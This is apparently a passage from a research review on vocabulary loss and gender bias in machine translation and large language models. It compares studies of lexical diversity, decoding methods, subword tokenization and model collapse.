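The feminine forms' share fell by more than half in the Transformer's French output and by about four-fifths in the LSTM's. Neither study reports masculine and feminine forms separately for any other word, so this is the closest they come to measuring gender bias.

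Rarity alone can't explain the loss. The masculine plural *présidents* is also rare, at about 2% of the total, yet all three systems used it roughly as often as the human text did. The likely reason is that the English "presidents" is visibly plural, while "president" has no gender marking, so the English often doesn't indicate that the feminine is needed. This suggests that frequent forms displace rare ones mainly where the English allows either, as with *heureux* and *heureuse*.

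The counts don't show how many of the changes were errors. A system may have rephrased the sentence or used another noun, and the Transformer used the word slightly less often overall than the human text. French speakers have long used the masculine title for women in some contexts, as in *Madame le président*, so a masculine form isn't always a mistake. Someone would have to check the sentences to find out how often the systems wrongly used a masculine form for a woman.

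Across all French words that appeared in at least two forms, average entropy was about 3% lower in the Transformer's output than in the human text, and about 8% lower in the output of the other two systems. The true loss may be larger, because a word that a system reduces to a single form drops out of the average instead of lowering it. Neither measure covers sentence structure, although Vanmassenhove and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings mentions a loss of "syntactic" richness.

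### When consistency is a virtue

One objection is that much of this loss is harmless, since a Spanish reader loses very little if "also" is nearly always translated as *también*. In a plain-language summary of the 2021 study, Vanmassenhove and colleagues again accept this point about vocabulary, but not about word forms that grammar requires. Their example is *présidentes*, which disappeared from the output of the LSTM and the Transformer.

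This is a weak example because the word occurred only eight times in the human text. A system with subword units can still produce the word, so its absence shows only that the systems assigned it a low probability. The fall in *présidente* from 1,490 to 617 is better evidence, although some of those changes may have been legitimate.

The objection is stronger against the other measures. Seven of the nine measure vocabulary, and the type/token ratio falls in the same way whether a translation loses *présidente* or an unnecessary synonym. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a translation has become less correct or just plainer.

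In 2021 the Transformer had the highest BLEU score for French, at 37.2 against 35.7 for the phrase-based system and 34.2 for the LSTM, and it also kept the most variety on most measures. These results don't suggest that better translation requires a poorer vocabulary, but three systems are too few to establish a general pattern.

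## Later tests of the vocabulary loss and its link to gender bias

In 2019 and 2021 Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained their own translation systems, all on parliamentary speeches. Other researchers have since looked for the same loss of vocabulary in commercial systems, competition entries and large language models, and their results conflict.

### Looking for the loss elsewhere

Professional translators often correct a machine's draft, a practice called post-editing. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited translations with raw machine output and with human translations made from scratch. The texts were news and subtitles, in sets of 101 to 1,000 sentences. In every set, the type/token ratio of the raw machine output was 3% to 11% lower than that of the human translation. The post-edited versions fell in between, 1% to 5% below the human ones. Toral attributes this to editors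 putting back some variety while the machine's draft still influences their choices.

The human translations in two of the three collections are an imperfect basis for comparison. In one, the translators worked from a Czech original, while the machines translated an English, German or Spanish version of it. In the other, volunteers may have written the human translations, while professionals did the post-editing. The third collection, Chinese news translated into English, has neither problem, and its machine output was about 7% below the human translation.

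Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt, an MT developer, heard Toral and Vanmassenhove present their results at the same conference in Dublin and doubted that either held for MT in general. In *Is MT really lexically less diverse than human translation?* (2020), he objected that Vanmassenhove's systems had too little training data and no subword units, and that Toral had tested too few strong systems. He measured the lexical diversity of more than 180 systems from the 2019 edition of WMT, an annual MT competition, on news in 14 translation directions. He discounted words that a system had copied from the source and, for translations into English, words too rare to be genuine. The human translation had the richest vocabulary in only one direction, English to German.

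Older WMT test sets, from 2015 to 2018, gave a different result. Half of each set was originally written in the target language, and that text was more varied than the output of every system. The systems were at a disadvantage because they worked from a human translation, which may already have lost some of the original's variety. Still, it seems to matter a great deal whether the human text is a translation or an original. The Europarl text in the 2019 and 2021 studies was a mixture of both.

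Brglez and Vintar (2022), in *Lexical Diversity in Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, even found more lexical diversity in machine translations than in human ones. They used three commercial systems to translate printer manuals, a cookbook and a novel from English into Slovenian, and measured diversity with MTLD, where a higher score means less repetition.

| | Human | Google phrase-based | Google neural | Microsoft neural |
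|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer manuals | 84.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| Cookbook | 164.2 | 187.6 | 196.8 | 162.9 |
| Novel | 148.4 | 177.5 | 158.7 | 175.9 |

The machine translations scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons, and in seven of nine on the type/token ratio. But some of this variety consists of mistakes, so a translator who consistently uses the correct term can score lower than a system that translates it in several wrong ways. The novel mentions a "class action" eight times, and the human translator always used the correct legal term, *skupinska tožba*. Microsoft's system translated it in eight ways, only one of them correct. Google's neural system translated "food processor" in 14 ways, including the Slovenian words for "tomato" and "washing machine".

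In *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested three large language models and the older model mBART on translation from English into Dutch, using 1,000 sentences each of news, poetry and literature. The table gives type/token ratios, multiplied by 1,000.

| | Human | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | Jamba 1.5 | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
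| News | 232.1 | 224.8 | 222.9 | 226.6 | 210.6 |
| Poetry | 338.4 | 301.5 | 302.7 | 288.2 | 270.4 |
| Literature | 206.3 | 207.3 | 207.7 | 208.6 | 196.6 |

The large gap for poetry is misleading because the Dutch poems are the originals, and the models were translating English translations of them back into Dutch. In news the three LLMs came within 4% of the human text, and in literature they were slightly ahead. Shterionov and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that found LLMs' literary translations more literal and less diverse than human ones.

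The choice of measure can reverse gaps this small. On MTLD, DeepSeek and Jamba scored slightly above the human text in news too. Language may also matter, since English–German stood out in the WMT data, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Genre is hard to separate from the origin of the human text, as the poems show. The loss is clearest when researchers compare machine translations with original writing, or test older and weaker systems. When they compare strong systems with human translations, the loss is small and sometimes absent.

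### Does favouring likely words cause gender bias?

A poor vocabulary and a masculine default could occur together without one causing the other. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of a system, leave the rest alone, and see whether the gender bias changes.

In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts and colleagues examined the way a system picks its words by comparing beam search with random sampling from the same kind of model. In German-to-English translation, sampling reproduced 35% of the human translators' uses of "she" and 33% of their uses of "her", compared with 4% and 2% for beam search.

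These figures exaggerate the effect of search. The researchers wanted both systems to have the same BLEU score, so they sampled from a fully trained model but stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data. A model trained so briefly may not have learned when to write "she".

Their results with fully trained models are more convincing. Beam search shifted the balance of pronouns towards the masculine in translation from German and French into English, and towards *sie* in translation into German. This word means "she", but also "they" and, with a capital letter, the polite "you", so it is more common than *er* ("he"). In each case, search alone pushed the output further towards the more common pronoun, whatever its gender, though the counts don't show how many individual pronouns were wrong.

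In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) changed beam search, without changing the trained model, so that its list of candidate translations varied more in gender. They then chose among the candidates using gender clues in the English sentence. This greatly improved accuracy for three language pairs on WinoMT, a test built around occupations and pronouns. The models could already produce the right forms, but ordinary beam search hadn't selected them. Because the method also uses gender clues, the improvement doesn't measure how much harm search does by itself.

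Simply switching to random sampling would be a bad remedy, since it lowered a fully trained model's score by 14 BLEU points in Roberts and colleagues' work. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, found a similar loss of quality in translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties. They measured how literally each translation followed the English, on a scale from 0 to 1, and scored its errors automatically from 0 to 25.

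| | Literalness | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.582 | 3.0 |
| NLLB, beam search | 0.615 | 6.9 |
| NLLB, sampling | 0.583 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.595 | 3.6 |

The results shown here are for the larger version of NLLB, an older neural system. Sampling made its translations about as free as a human translator's but nearly doubled its error score. Even the literalness figure makes NLLB look better than it is, because the researchers calculated it only from translations with few errors.

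Gemma 4, a recent LLM from Google, came close to the human translators in both respects, even though it always chose the most likely next word. This method therefore doesn't have to produce stiff translations if the model's probabilities are good enough. The experiment didn't test whether the same holds for gender.

How a system divides words into pieces also affects its gender bias. Gaido, Savoldi, Bentivogli and colleagues (2021), in *How to Split*, trained speech translation systems from English into French and Italian with five ways of dividing the target language. The standard subword method gave better overall translations than single letters but produced more gender bias. A system that combined the two kept the overall quality of subwords and benefited from the better handling of gender by single letters.

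The researchers had suspected the standard method because French and Italian often form the feminine by adding letters to the masculine, as with *professeur* and *professeure*. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) found that tokenizers, the programs that split words, usually cut feminine names of occupations into more pieces than masculine ones. The gap was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine often just replaces a letter, as in *consejero* and *consejera*. The study's explanation, which doesn't depend on length, is that feminine forms are probably rarer in the training text. The splitting algorithm keeps common letter sequences whole, so a rare form is more likely to be split.

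Rarity can therefore hurt feminine forms at least twice, when the algorithm splits words and when the system searches for a likely translation. The second effect has better experimental support, because changing only the search altered both the overall distribution of words and the balance of pronouns. This result is also good evidence that vocabulary loss and gender bias share a cause.

It is not evidence for the 2019 paper's stronger suggestion that a lack of diversity might itself cause gender bias. Subword units are a reason to doubt that suggestion. The Transformer's vocabulary was much richer in the 2021 study, which used subword units, than in the 2019 study, which didn't, yet Gaido and colleagues found that systems using subword units handled gender worse than those using single letters. The baselines differ, so this is only suggestive.

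### Large language models and the loss of rare forms

Vanmassenhove (2025) extends the argument from translation systems to language itself in *Losing our Tail, Again*, a position paper she has since revised. The "tail" is the many words and forms that each occur rarely. She argues that LLMs favour likely forms and that their output returns to the web, where developers collect text to train the next models. Repeated often enough, this can lead to model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety by learning from machine-made text, and rare forms tend to disappear first.

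She presents the 2019 and 2021 studies as early evidence. She writes that rare forms may vanish under iterative training and gives the example of the plural *présidentes*, which disappeared in the 2021 experiment. But no system in that experiment was trained on another system's French. The word was lost in a single pass, so it can't illustrate a loss that builds up over several passes.

In *Propagating machine translation traits to predict potential impact on the target language*, Aranberri and Pascual (2025) repeatedly trained translation systems on machine-translated text. They trained the first English–Spanish system on 8 million sentence pairs from the web. They used it to translate another 8 million English sentences, trained a second system on the result, and continued until they had ten further generations. Each system then translated the same million test sentences.

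The original Spanish side of the test set contained 299,158 different words. The first system used 17.15% fewer, and the second used only 0.94% fewer than the first. Later changes were smaller, and the last system used 68 more different words than the one before it. The variety of inflected forms also dropped with the first system and then hardly changed. Translation quality, however, fell by about 3 BLEU points over the ten generations.

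This supports the 2021 finding that a system loses rare words in one pass, but not the idea that the loss continues steadily afterwards. On the Spanish side, the test was harsher than real life because every system after the first learned only from machine-generated Spanish. A developer who kept human text in the training data would also keep its rare forms. The test was gentler in that each generation received new English sentences from the web, which an LLM learning from its own freely generated text would not. The averages for inflection could also hide the loss of a particular group of forms, such as feminine titles.

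Vanmassenhove's other main argument is that measuring diversity within individual translations can miss a loss of diversity across all of them. Suppose half of all translators always render "also" as *también* and the other half always use *además*. Readers as a whole then meet both words equally often. A model that uses *también* nine times in ten and *además* once would look more varied than any single translator, but if everyone used it, *además* would fall from half of all cases to a tenth.

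*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) makes the kind of comparison she has in mind, but with essays instead of translations. In the study, 240 people each wrote an essay on the same question, and four ChatGPT models each wrote 30. On average, the models' essays scored higher on all six measures of lexical diversity. The measures score each essay separately, so 30 nearly identical essays could all score well.

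The blind spot is real, but that doesn't prove that uniformity lies behind it. Vanmassenhove cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that different LLMs gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. The evidence for translation is thinner. Shterionov and colleagues sorted their Dutch translations into five groups by vocabulary and concluded that the LLMs resembled one another more than they resembled the human translators. But the groups were barely separate, scoring below 0.005 on a scale from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (clearly distinct), and human and machine translations fell into them in almost the same proportions. A second test provides somewhat better evidence. A program that guessed who had produced each translation generally recognised the human ones more reliably than any single LLM's, which suggests the LLMs are harder to tell apart.

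Vanmassenhove acknowledges that she comes from a tradition that values linguistic richness, and that researchers with a more practical outlook might see its loss as greater efficiency or standardisation. That view is easier to defend for synonyms than for forms that grammar requires.

Some evidence suggests that people are adopting vocabulary typical of LLMs. Shterionov and colleagues describe a study of millions of medical abstracts in which "delve", "crucial" and "significant" abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release. Other studies they cite found words associated with LLMs in conference talks and everyday speech. This research concerns LLMs in general, so it doesn't show what translation contributes. It also doesn't quite match the pattern of 2019 and 2021, in which common words displaced rare ones, because "delve" was fairly uncommon before LLMs began producing it often.
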